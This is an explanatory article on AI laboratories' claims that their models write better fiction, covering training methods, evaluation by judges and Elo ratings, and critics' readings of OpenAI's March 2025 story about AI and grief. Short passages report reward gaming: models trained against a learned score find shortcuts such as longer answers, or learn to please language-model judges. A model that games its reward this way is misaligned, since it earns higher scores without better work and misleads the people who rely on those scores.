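# Claims of better fiction from AI laboratories, and how independent readers judged them

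## How fiction by language models is produced and judged

A language model is a program that writes by predicting what comes next in a text, after training on a very large amount of writing. In 2025 and 2026, several laboratories that build these models said their newest ones wrote better fiction. Most of the attention went to a short story about AI and grief that OpenAI's chief executive published in March 2025, and to the writing claims OpenAI made for its model GPT-5 that August. Critics, novelists, ordinary readers and other language models have since judged the results, and they disagree. This is partly a matter of taste, but people have also tested different claims with different judges, and laboratories have far less to guide them when training models to write stories than when training them to write code.

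### From raw text to an assistant's prose

Most laboratories keep their training methods private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes every stage of training a model. The first stage uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Two much shorter stages follow, the first weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the second towards long documents. The result is a base model. It will continue a half-finished story, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because its training text includes lists of questions.

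Post-training is all the training after that, which turns the base model into an assistant and shapes how it answers and in what style. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts with good responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and becomes more likely to produce the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The preferred response need not be one that a reader chose. For one version of Olmo 3, the preferred responses came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which something scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

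What this does to fiction is measurable. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, along with 330 workshop and self-published ones, and cut each at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through. Four snapshots of one Olmo model then continued every story: the base model, and the model after each step of post-training. The researchers compared the continuations, sentence by sentence, with what the human author had written. These are the figures for *The New Yorker*:

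| Measure | Human author | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | about 20% | about 47% | about 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | about 21% | about 33% | about 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | about 29% | about 13% | about 45% |
| Variety of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | about 6 | about 0.5 |

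Unevenness here is the spread of the jumps in topic from one sentence to the next, divided by the average jump. It is high when a story stays on one topic and then jumps to another. The base model has more than twice the human share of conflict, and its style varies widely. Post-training reduces both the conflict and the variation in style to well below the human level. Most of the change in topic rhythm and style had happened by the end of DPO, and the reinforcement learning after it barely changed either measure.

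Li and colleagues ran no test with readers and rightly make no claim about quality, since many good stories are quiet. The style is still easy to recognise. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from fiction, news, essays and other kinds of text. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. So much of what people call "AI style" comes from post-training and is not inevitable in machine-written text.

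### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score, which in the older approach comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version that replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used such rewards. For each question the model makes 16 attempts. A program scores each one, and training works from how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

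advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, without showing the model a worked solution.

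DeepSeek's prompt also told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but the reward covered only the answer and the format. During training, the reasoning grew longer, and the model began to check its work and start over. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A reasoning model is one that has had this kind of training and works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. Not every model trained with reinforcement learning is a reasoning model. The "Think" and "Instruct" versions of Olmo 3 both went through reinforcement learning, but only "Think" writes out its reasoning.

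Code suits this method very well. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a program can run the function on 3, 1, 2 and check whether it returns 1, 2, 3. Ettinger and colleagues tried two rewards: the share of tests the code passed, and a score of 1 for passing them all and 0 otherwise. Someone had to choose the tests, but the scoring requires no human judgment.

A program can check some features of a story. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) added rewards for sentence length, paragraphing and semicolons, and these features moved back towards their human distribution. But a story can have a typical human number of semicolons and still be lifeless. For open-ended requests, the Olmo 3 recipe has another language model read the response and score it from 0 to 1, without a reference answer. A different judge might well score the same story differently, because the score depends on the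 judge's preferences.

In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The first of five properties he lists as making a task trainable is that everyone agrees what good solutions are, which is not true of fiction. Guo and colleagues found it hard to build dependable reward models for writing, and warn that long training against a learned score turns up shortcuts that raise the score without improving the work. Writing longer answers is a common shortcut when the judge prefers them. Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in their last stage of reinforcement learning. A reward model is also limited by its raters because, as *Aligning Autoresearch* points out, the preferences of non-experts cannot certify expert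 quality.

Developers can still train models on fiction. *Writing-Zero* (2025), for instance, first trains a judge model to critique and compare two pieces of writing, then uses its verdicts as the reward. The quality of the judge therefore limits how good the trained model's writing can be.

### Three claims that need different tests

"The model writes better now" can mean at least three things, and announcements and reviews slide between them.

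A claim of better fiction can mean that the new model writes better than its predecessor. Testers can check this without any human writing by giving both models the same prompts and settings, without selecting the best outputs, and asking judges who don't know which model wrote which text to choose the better one. A single good story from the new model can't show that it is better, because readers don't know what the old model would have written from the same prompt or how many attempts were discarded.

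A much bigger claim is that the model writes as well as skilled people. Testing this requires stories by such people, ideally written to the same prompt and at a similar length. The choice of people matters a lot, because beating business students at film synopses is weaker evidence than beating a published novelist at the kind of fiction the novelist writes. Improvement over a predecessor is little evidence for this claim, since a model can improve every year and remain a mediocre writer.

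The third meaning is that the model is a useful collaborator, which a contest between finished texts hardly tests. A more suitable experiment would randomly assign some writers to work with the model and others to work without it (or with the older model), then compare what they produce, how long it takes and whether they would work that way again. A model with no voice of its own might still be good at spotting a middle chapter that drags. Help that benefits individual writers can also have a drawback across their work as a group. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved individual stories but made them more alike.

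### The judges

Four kinds of judge appear in this debate. Critics read a piece closely and publish a verdict with reasons that readers can check against the text, but they usually judge a single text whose origin they already know. Professional writers draw on their experience of solving the same problems in their own work. Ordinary readers are the audience for most fiction. Automated judges are language models asked to score a text or choose the better of two, and they are popular because they are cheap and unaffected by fatigue. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) still treats human evaluation as the gold standard, but notes that it is expensive and that human judges often disagree. It describes general-purpose automated judges as potentially unreliable and biased. One possible bias is self-preference, the tendency to favour text written by the judge itself or by related models.

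In this debate, "expert" usually means someone with professional experience or graduate training in writing. The exact definition varies by study, so two groups of experts may both be good judges without being interchangeable. One study counted creative-writing professors, literary agents and authors with a graduate degree in writing. Another, *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from the company ByteDance, hired its experts through an annotation service, tested them on sample critiques and trained them for eight hours.

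How fiction is judged seems to depend a great deal on who reads it. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) pooled five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, measured 17 features of each story, and estimated which features predicted each reader's choices. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to thematic development, rhetorical variety and how feeling changes through a story. Marco and colleagues use this to explain why ordinary readers have sometimes favoured AI texts in studies, while literary experts favoured professional writers. The explanation is plausible, but each dataset had its own kind of reader, so the experts and the lay readers were mostly judging different stories.

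### Rubrics, pairs and blinding

A rubric is a written list of criteria on which a judge scores a text. *Beyond Correctness* uses one that runs from 0 to 3. A text that is fundamentally flawed or off topic scores 0, a technically correct one that follows a template scores 1, a competent but predictable one scores 2, and a creative one "suitable for publication" scores 3. Rubrics help judges look at the same things and show where a text fell short. Judges still rely on taste, because they have to decide what is predictable and what a publisher would accept.

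In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts written to the same prompt and says which is better. Most people find this easier than deciding whether a story deserves a 2 or a 3, and a strict judge and a lenient one can give the same answer. However, the choice doesn't show how much better the winning text is. Many projects combine pairwise comparison with scoring. *Beyond Correctness* had annotators score texts on the rubric, then kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, collected over 5,000 pairwise choices for its Hemingway-bench and also had its judges rate eight qualities, such as creativity, coherence and humour.

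Surge AI's comparisons were also blind, so the judges did not know who or what wrote each text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how much authorship labels affect judgments. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had the language model GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage in each pair better matched the named style. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with true labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The difference between true and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 points for the language models, which went from 29.8% to 64.1%. Matching a style is a narrower question than literary merit, but a vaguer question probably wouldn't make judges more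 resistant to labels.

Blinding hides a story's author label, but someone who has read a lot of AI writing may still guess the author from the prose.

### What an Elo rating measures

Thousands of pairwise results are hard to take in, so leaderboards usually boil them down to one number per model. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, describe the usual practice in "arena" tests, where a user sees two models' responses to a request and picks a winner or declares a draw. The organisers treat this as a game of chess and apply the Elo system, which predicts results from the gap between two ratings. If one model stands *d* points above another, then

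expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The expected score is the share of comparisons the higher-rated model should win, counting a draw as half a win. After each result, a model's rating rises if it did better than expected and falls if it did worse.

For a gap of 5 points, 10^(−5/400) is about 0.97, and 1/1.97 gives the higher-rated model a 51% chance of being chosen. For practical purposes the two models are even, although a leaderboard ranks one above the other. A gap of 100 points gives 1/1.56, or 64%. A gap of 161 points gives 1/1.40, or about 72%, which is a clear lead, though judges would still choose the lower-rated model in more than a quarter of comparisons.

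The formula uses only the gap between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore ranks a model against the others on the list, on those prompts and according to those judges, and does not measure absolute quality. If ten models all wrote badly, one would still come first, perhaps by 161 points. If the pool contains no stories by human writers, the top rating is no evidence either way on whether the model writes as well as skilled people.

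## What the laboratories claimed, and the evidence they gave

The laboratories' announcements include very little of this kind of testing. Of the seven in this table, only xAI's included a score for creative writing, and a language model assigned that score.

| Date | Model | Claim about writing | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | "excels at helping with writing and design" | Collaborator, and better than GPT-4o | Testers' impressions and preferences; no fiction sample |
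| March 2025 | Unnamed model (OpenAI) | "good at creative writing" | Better than earlier AI, by implication | One story |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | "our most capable writing collaborator yet" | Collaborator, and better than earlier models | Side-by-side texts; no score |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 (xAI) | "exceptionally capable in creative, emotional, and collaborative interactions" | Better than earlier models | Benchmark score; side-by-side social media posts |
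| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None about fiction | None | None |
| Second half of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Documents that "match your writing and visual style" | Collaborator, for office work | A customer's testimonial about clearer reports |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | None about fiction | None | None |

These laboratories' claims are about improvement on earlier models and usefulness to people who write. None of them claimed that a model writes as well as a skilled human author, although phrases such as "literary depth", which OpenAI used to describe GPT-5, encourage readers to infer a bigger claim.

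### GPT-4.5 and the story about grief

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview", partly to find out what people would do with it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credited the model with "stronger aesthetic intuition and creativity" and recommended it to developers for writing help and brainstorming, among other things. The release's technical document, *GPT-4.5 System Card*, also praises the model for helping users with "their creative writing". The same passage reports that internal testers found the model warm and intuitive, but not how many of them tried writing fiction with it or what they wrote.

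OpenAI built GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, mainly by putting more computing power and data into learning from raw text. In early 2025 it advertised "creative insights without reasoning" as one of the benefits. GPT-4.5 was worse at maths than OpenAI's small reasoning model, o3-mini, scoring 36.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition against o3-mini's 87.3%.

The launch also included three sets of human comparisons, in which OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's response to GPT-4o's on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries, leads of roughly 48, 94 and 49 Elo points. People can prefer a response because it is more accurate or better laid out, so these percentages don't measure the quality of the prose alone. OpenAI's printed example was a reply to someone who had failed a test. GPT-4.5 offers a few sympathetic sentences and asks whether the person wants to talk, while the reply beside it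 lists six numbered tips. GPT-4.5's reply is clearly kinder, but it doesn't show whether the model writes better fiction.

Twelve days later, on 11 March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced another new model on the social network X. In the post, which the commentary *They Took My Job* reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI had trained the model, that it was "good at creative writing", and that he was not sure how or when it would come out. He also wrote that this was the first time something written by AI had really struck him. His prompt asked for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* puts the story at 1,172 words. Its narrator is a chatbot, and a woman named Mila talks to it about losing her partner, Kai.

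The Week and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has trained a fiction writing AI model* (2025) both slightly exaggerate Altman's claim by saying he called the model "really good". In the post, he called it "good", and the word "really" appears in the next sentence, before "struck".

Critics disagreed about the story's quality, but even a masterpiece would have been weak evidence for a claim about the model, because Altman didn't include an older model's answer for comparison or say how many attempts were made. He also chose a narrow kind of story, in which a narrator that sounds like a machine is no handicap. To his credit, he published the prompt, so anyone can give it to another model and compare the results, but nobody outside OpenAI could try a second prompt on the new model.

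### What became of the March model

The model behind the March story was presumably not GPT-4.5, which was already on sale when Altman wrote that he did not know when the new model would come out. GPT-5 is a more natural guess, since OpenAI released it five months later and emphasized its writing. But OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 doesn't mention the story or the earlier model.

The online publication Every ran an essay in response to Altman's post, then reissued it after GPT-5 came out as *Can AI Write Creatively?* (Purohit, 2025). In their introduction to the new version, dated 26 August, the editors write that it is unclear whether the March model was GPT-5 or something OpenAI never released. OpenAI does not seem to have settled the matter since. The model may also have been an experiment that never became a product itself but whose training methods went into GPT-5, though this is a guess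 too.

Readers' opinions of GPT-5's fiction neither confirm nor refute Altman's March claim, because he may have been writing about a different model.

### GPT-5: two poems and no score

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company named writing, coding and health as three of ChatGPT's most common uses and promised progress in all of them. It made several different claims about writing within a few paragraphs:

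- GPT-5 has "state-of-the-art performance" in a list of fields that includes writing. This is a claim to match or beat every other model, including those of competitors.
- It is OpenAI's best "writing collaborator" so far, and can help users develop a rough idea into "resonant writing with literary depth and rhythm".
- It copes "more reliably" with "structural ambiguity", such as unrhymed iambic pentameter, or free verse that flows naturally.
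- It is better at helping with everyday reports, emails and memos.

The third claim is the easiest to test. A line of iambic pentameter has ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed, and Shakespeare used the unrhymed kind in most of his plays. "Structural ambiguity" is a strange description of it, since it's one of the stricter structures in English. "More reliably" is a claim about a rate. To check it, OpenAI could have asked GPT-5 and an older model for a hundred passages each and counted the lines that keep the metre without rhyming, but the launch post contains no such count. A program could do much of the counting, although a perfect score wouldn't mean the verse was perfect, because good poets break the metre on purpose.

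OpenAI offered sample texts from GPT-5 beside those of an older model. *Here's everything in GPT-5 that's new and different* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that the samples included wedding toasts and poems. One pair of poems responds to a request for a short poem with "an emotional impact" about a widow in Kyoto who keeps finding her late husband's socks in strange places.

Both poems are twelve lines long. GPT-4o's has a title, "Where Socks Shouldn't Be", and three four-line stanzas whose second and fourth lines rhyme. The widow finds socks among the rice bowls, behind a broom and in the kotatsu, a heated table. One sock is "dusted with plum blossoms and doubt", where "doubt" seems to be there mainly to rhyme with "out". At the end she never asks how the socks return, and "only hopes he doesn't mind".

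GPT-5's poem has no title and no rhyme. The socks are in a tea tin, beside a rack for wooden sandals, and under a futon. The widow hangs them on a bamboo pole, where they become "black flags of a country that no longer exists". She then counts them, which the poem compares to counting blessings, breaths or the steps to a door that opens "only when you stop knocking".

In its comments under the two poems, OpenAI praised GPT-5's for a stronger ending, clear imagery and metaphors that create "a vivid sense of culture and place", and criticised GPT-4o's for a predictable structure and for "telling instead of showing". Some of this is fair. The flags are an effective image, and they reveal more about a marriage than anything in GPT-4o's poem. The point about place is weaker, because GPT-4o's poem also has a temple bell, along with tatami mats and a kotatsu. The ending OpenAI admired is arguably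 the worst part of GPT-5's poem. A door that opens when you stop knocking sounds wise, but it's hard to connect with the socks, and by then the poem has already compared the socks, or counting them, to a koi, flags, blessings and breaths. GPT-5's poem is probably still the better one.

OpenAI's evidence here is one pair of poems, and a footnote strengthens it slightly. It says that for each prompt, OpenAI took responses from both GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 and showed the better one, so GPT-5 was not compared with the weaker response. For this prompt, the better response was GPT-4o's. But OpenAI did not say how many poems GPT-5 wrote for the prompt, how many prompts it tried, or who decided which response was better.

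GPT-4.5 is also missing from the comparison, which is a bigger problem. OpenAI had recommended that model for its creativity in February, and GPT-5 was now replacing it in ChatGPT, along with GPT-4o and o3. If GPT-5 is the company's best writing collaborator "yet", it should beat GPT-4.5, but the launch post has no evidence that it does.

The samples are also poor evidence for the claim that the model is a collaborator. For the sock poem, someone typed two sentences and the model returned a finished poem, which tests what it writes alone. A demonstration of collaboration would have started with a writer's rough draft and shown what the writer did with the model's help.

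### The scores that other fields got

The rest of the GPT-5 post gives many figures. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a 2025 mathematics competition, 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real-world coding problems) and 46.2% on HealthBench Hard (a test of health answers). OpenAI singled out maths, coding, visual perception and health in its summary of the evaluations, but not writing, which is one of the three headline uses at the top of the page.

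Nobody can mark a poem the way a program marks code, but HealthBench didn't need that kind of marking either. It uses realistic conversations and a rubric that physicians wrote. OpenAI could have asked novelists and poets to write a rubric for fiction. These writers would have agreed with each other less than physicians do, because a health answer can be simply wrong, so the score would have deserved less trust.

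A blind comparison, in which a few dozen expert writers judged unlabelled stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, would have avoided most of that difficulty. OpenAI ran a much larger comparison on "economically valuable" reasoning tasks. In the same post, it reports that outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer, to the ordinary reasoning version on 67.8% of more than 1,000 prompts.

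OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with human professionals on an internal benchmark of work from more than 40 occupations, of which the post names law, logistics, sales and engineering. With reasoning on, the model matched or outperformed the experts in roughly half the cases. This is the only result in the launch that resembles a test against skilled people, but it can't be assumed to hold for fiction.

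### Grok 4.1 and a benchmark for creative writing

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and offered a good deal more evidence. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) also explains, briefly, how the company trained the model's style. It reused the reinforcement learning system behind the earlier Grok 4, but style and personality are not things a program can check. So xAI had reasoning models act as reward models, judging responses and helping to improve them at scale.

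In the best-designed test of the launch, xAI ran blind comparisons between Grok 4.1 and the previous model. From 1 to 14 November, it quietly gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users. The new model won 64.78% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 106 Elo points. This is good evidence that users preferred the new Grok to the old one, but the comparisons covered everything that people ask a chatbot, and xAI gave no separate figure for stories.

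xAI also reported first place on LMArena, a public arena leaderboard with blind voting. There the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 had 1483 points, which xAI described as a "commanding margin" of 31 over the best model from any other company. By the Elo formula, a 31-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. This ranking, too, was for text in general.

For fiction, xAI used Creative Writing v3, an EQ-Bench benchmark judged by a language model. Each model answers 32 prompts three times, producing 96 pieces, and receives a rubric score and an Elo rating. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists Elo ratings of 1721.9 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and about 1708.6 without. With a 13-point gap, the reasoning version would be expected to win about 52% of the time, so reasoning made almost no difference on this benchmark.

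xAI doesn't claim in its text that Grok 4.1 was the best creative writer on the benchmark. Analytics India Magazine's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4.1 Is the Best AI Model on LMArena Text* puts both versions "among the top three", which leaves room for a rival above them. LLM Stats ranks Grok first, but its list is a poor guide because developers reported the scores of all 13 models themselves, and the list appears to mix two scales. The third-place model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a score of 87.5%, while the average score on the page is 264.597. That average makes sense only if the site combined two Elo ratings above 1,700 with eleven fractions below 1. On such a list, any model with an Elo rating would rank above any model with a rubric score.

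xAI produced its own numbers as well, and at launch it was still working with the benchmark's creators to get them onto the official leaderboard. That is a fairly minor worry, since others can run the benchmark too. The training method is a more serious one. xAI trained Grok 4.1 to please language models and then measured its writing with a language model. If the judges in training and the judge in the benchmark share a taste for, say, dense metaphor, then a model that learned to supply dense metaphor would score higher without any human reader liking it more. xAI didn't name its reward models, so outsiders can't tell how similar the judges were. A blind test of the same 96 texts with human readers would have helped.

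Like OpenAI, xAI published a before-and-after sample. The prompt asks for a "hit X post" in which Grok discovers that it is conscious. The previous Grok produced one breathless paragraph with emojis and two hashtags, including the phrase "ready to vibe with a sentient AI". Grok 4.1's version is longer and written in short lines, with servers "humming like blood in my ears" and a joke about still working out the boundaries of consciousness. It ends by addressing Musk as "dad". The second post is funnier and easier to read, but the first is so bad that improving on it shows little. Neither is a short story. As with Altman's example in March, the prompt asked an AI to write as an AI, which is easier than inventing a different character.

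### Later launches talk about work

The bibliography *‘GPT-5’ directory* lists OpenAI's next launch posts, whose titles advertise GPT-5.1 as "more conversational" and GPT-5.2 as a model for "professional work" and long-running agents. The posts themselves may still make claims about fiction.

OpenAI's post *GPT-6 Astra*, about its flagship model of the second half of 2026, makes no claim about fiction. It discusses writing as part of office work. According to OpenAI, the model produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations that follow the user's templates and match the user's style, and it leaves out information the task doesn't need. A novelist might also want a collaborator who can match a style, but OpenAI's examples are things like slides that "succinctly convey key points".

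The evidence for better prose is a testimonial from Silas Alberti of Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, who praised Astra's writing and found its reports on software tests "clearer and more concise". Alberti is well placed to judge such reports, though a company launching a product will quote its happier customers. Clarity and concision might even get in the way in fiction, where a character may need to be vague or long-winded. The post has dozens of benchmark scores, but none for creative writing.

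When Anthropic launched its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, it described strengths in software engineering, knowledge work, vision and science, but made no literary claims. It did report a blind test whose method would suit fiction well. Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, with those from earlier Claude models, without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses about 80% of the time. Like readers comparing stories, they had no answer key when they judged. However, Anthropic could later test some of the hypotheses in experiments, which can't be done to settle which of two stories is better.

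By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* was presenting the newest version as a model for the "hardest technical work". The page covers coding, scientific research, finance and the design of 3D objects. Its benchmark table includes protein design and robotics but no test of creative writing. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the rubric (66.1% to 61.2%) but lower in Elo rating (1785 to 1800). The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the scoring method, even for business documents.

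None of this means that the models of 2026 write worse fiction than their predecessors, or that the laboratories have stopped working on it. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday work, so the Fable page is not an obvious place for advice to novelists. Anyone who wants to know whether these two flagship models write better stories will have to ask people who have read the stories.

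## Critics' readings of OpenAI's short story about AI and grief

The story that Sam Altman posted in March 2025 has had more careful readers than most published short stories. Novelists, critics and scholars of narrative went through it almost line by line and reached opposite verdicts. But admirers and detractors picked the same line as its worst, and some of them also agreed on the best.

### Mila, Kai and the marigolds

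The narrator, an unnamed language model, begins by admitting that it has been told to write a story that is metafictional, literary, about AI and grief, and "above all" original. It then invents a woman called Mila, explaining that in its training data the name tends to come with poems about snow and recipes for bread. Mila has lost a man called Kai. She gives the narrator his texts and emails so that it can imitate him, and they talk for months, partly about the marigolds he always planted too early. When she asks whether it gets better, the narrator tells her that it becomes part of your skin.

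Partway through, the narrator interrupts itself to say that Mila and Kai don't exist, then goes back to them. Mila's visits become rarer and stop. Engineers update the model, and it loses some of what it knew. The narrator decides that its grief, if it has any, is that it can never hold on to a loss, because it forgets everything between sessions. Finally, it describes how a proper ending would go, with someone like Mila opening a window on rain and marigolds, and imagines itself waving from the edge of the page.

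Coyne (2025) explains in *Metafiction and melancholy* that metafiction can put its author on the page either by giving a character that role or by having the real author step into the story. OpenAI's story does a bit of both, since its narrator is a character who claims to be the program writing it. On Ohio State University's Project Narrative podcast, the narrative scholar Stefan Iversen sorts the story into three levels: Mila and Kai at the bottom, the narrator and the "you" it talks to above them, and whoever gave the instructions at the top. Most of the sentences are about the narrator.

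The most prominent admirer was the British novelist Jeanette Winterson (2025), in *A writer's viewpoint OpenAI's short story is beautiful*, published in The Guardian. Winterson prefers to call AI "alternative intelligence" and thinks people need its capacity to be "other". Four more authors were divided in *'A computer's joke, on us'* (Harkaway, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025), which the same newspaper published on 14 March. The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025) quotes all four. Kamila Shamsie had stopped examining the text by the third sentence and was "simply enjoying it". Nick Harkaway found an "elegant emptiness" in it, and compared the feeling of a relationship with such a program to a bird falling in love with its reflection in a window.

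### Whether the images make sense

In the story's second sentence, the narrator describes the constraints of its instructions as "humming like a server farm at midnight", regimented, and "powered by someone else's need". Max Norman, in The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"*, asks why it is midnight and whether humming isn't the opposite of regimented. In a Vulture interview quoted in the journalist Max Read's newsletter, the literary scholar Ezra Feldman finds the image beautiful but attached to the wrong thing, because constraints don't hum. The journalist Mathew Ingram, in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, concedes that they probably don't but likes the line anyway because it is evocative.

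The critics mostly agree on what the words mean but disagree about whether a metaphor has to hold up when readers think about it. Ingram defends the story's metaphor by noting that Shakespeare got away with taking arms against a sea of troubles. That comparison is generous, because Shakespeare's clash of images suits the speech. Fighting the sea with weapons is futile, and Hamlet is wondering whether to resist at all. The server farm also suits its story, more than Feldman allows, since the narrator runs on servers and writes only because someone else wanted a story. "Midnight" adds only atmosphere, since servers hum all day.

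Feldman's favourite clause was "grief, as I've learned, is a delta". The novelist Lincoln Michel, who treats the story as a student's submission in Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM*, can't see why anyone likes it. The comparison is obscure if "delta" means the mouth of a river, and the line amounts to "grief is a difference" if it is the mathematical term. The rest of the sentence shows that the mathematical meaning is intended, and Michel is right that the line sounds plainer when "difference" replaces "delta".

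But there is also a pun here that neither of them mentions. Engineers use "delta" for the change an update makes to a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the narrator has just been through an update. *They Took My Job* reproduces a comment in which someone who posts as "roon", and says they run OpenAI's creative-writing project, notices a similar joke in "loss", which is also the name of the number that measures a model's errors during training. People who have trained a model will catch more of these jokes, which may partly explain why the story was well received in the industry that produced it.

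Some of the literal-minded objections are too harsh. The narrator says that for "you", a blinking cursor is "the small anxious pulse of a heart at rest". Norman and Michel both object that a heart can't be anxious and at rest, but the heart of someone sitting still in front of a blank page can be both. Norman's objection to "pronouns were never meant for me" is stronger, because the line itself uses a pronoun.

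None of these critics defends the description of Thursday as "that liminal day that tastes of almost-Friday". Norman thinks any writer responsible for it should get community service. Even Ingram criticizes it, saying that writers use "liminal" (on a threshold) because they think it makes them sound smart.

The passage about the update is arguably the story's high point. Before the update, the narrator knew that selenium "tastes of rubber bands"; afterwards, selenium is just an element in a table. "They don't tell you what they take," it says of the engineers. Feldman thought that sentence was really good. The technology writer Patrick McKenzie, in a post that *They Took My Job* also reproduces, thought that giants of the genre would wish they had written it. Michel, who considers most of the prose pretty bad, called the passage nice. The passage describes a small, odd loss, includes a short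 sentence without metaphor, and for once has something happen to the narrator.

Michelle Santiago Cortés disagrees in ArtReview's *Sam Altman's AI Short Story, Reviewed*, listing the selenium among the "ersatz sensory rhetoric for grief" that the model produces once Mila has supplied Kai's messages. The criticism fits another phrase on the list, "salt on every tongue", quite well. But the selenium has nothing to do with Mila or Kai, and the narrator mentions it as a fact it has lost.

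### Self-reference in place of a plot

Ingram quotes Winterson praising the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding". The comedian and novelist David Baddiel argues similarly, according to The Express Tribune. He agrees with readers who find much of the story "sound without sense", but still calls it "genuinely clever" because the AI uses a human emotion to undercut its own pretensions to humanity. If that is the point, it hardly matters that Mila is a thin character, because she is a handful of phrases from a training set and the subject is the narrator's inability to mourn her.

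Iversen and his host on Project Narrative, Jim Phelan, tried hard to read the story as a success on these terms before they criticised it. Their sympathetic reading describes what would be a good plan for a story, in which Mila's arc and the machine narrator's move in opposite directions. Mila grieves, talks to the machine and recovers enough to leave. Her leaving gives the machine a loss of its own, which it can describe but not feel.

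These critics object that the plan depends on readers caring about Mila, but she never becomes a character they can care about. The narrator presents her as an invention from the moment she appears, so its later announcement that she doesn't exist reveals nothing. Iversen sums this up as "too much meta and too little fiction". Near the end the narrator also promises a twist, that somebody typed a prompt, but the first sentence has already given it away. Iversen also counts three or four places where the story seems to end before it does.

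Michel also noticed the spoiled twist and thought it made the story read like an unrevised draft. It could be a joke about writers who feel obliged to include a twist, but the joke would work better if the narrator, who mentions the prompt at the start, didn't later say it "wasn't supposed to" mention it.

In Counter Craft, Michel accepts that experimental fiction can do without a plot, but he asks for an "idea arc", in which the central idea grows or gets more complicated. He finds only the same idea repeated in new metaphors. The story never explains why Mila stops coming. She might be bored, feeling better, or in deeper despair, and any of these would have developed the idea. Iversen suggests, not entirely seriously, that perhaps a new chatbot came out and she preferred it, which would have made a sharper story.

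Michel slightly overstates the lack of movement. Early on, the narrator can only repeat what other people have said about grief. By the end it has located its own grief in forgetting, which is a better idea. The problem is that this change comes from an engineer's offstage update rather than from anything that happens between Mila and the narrator.

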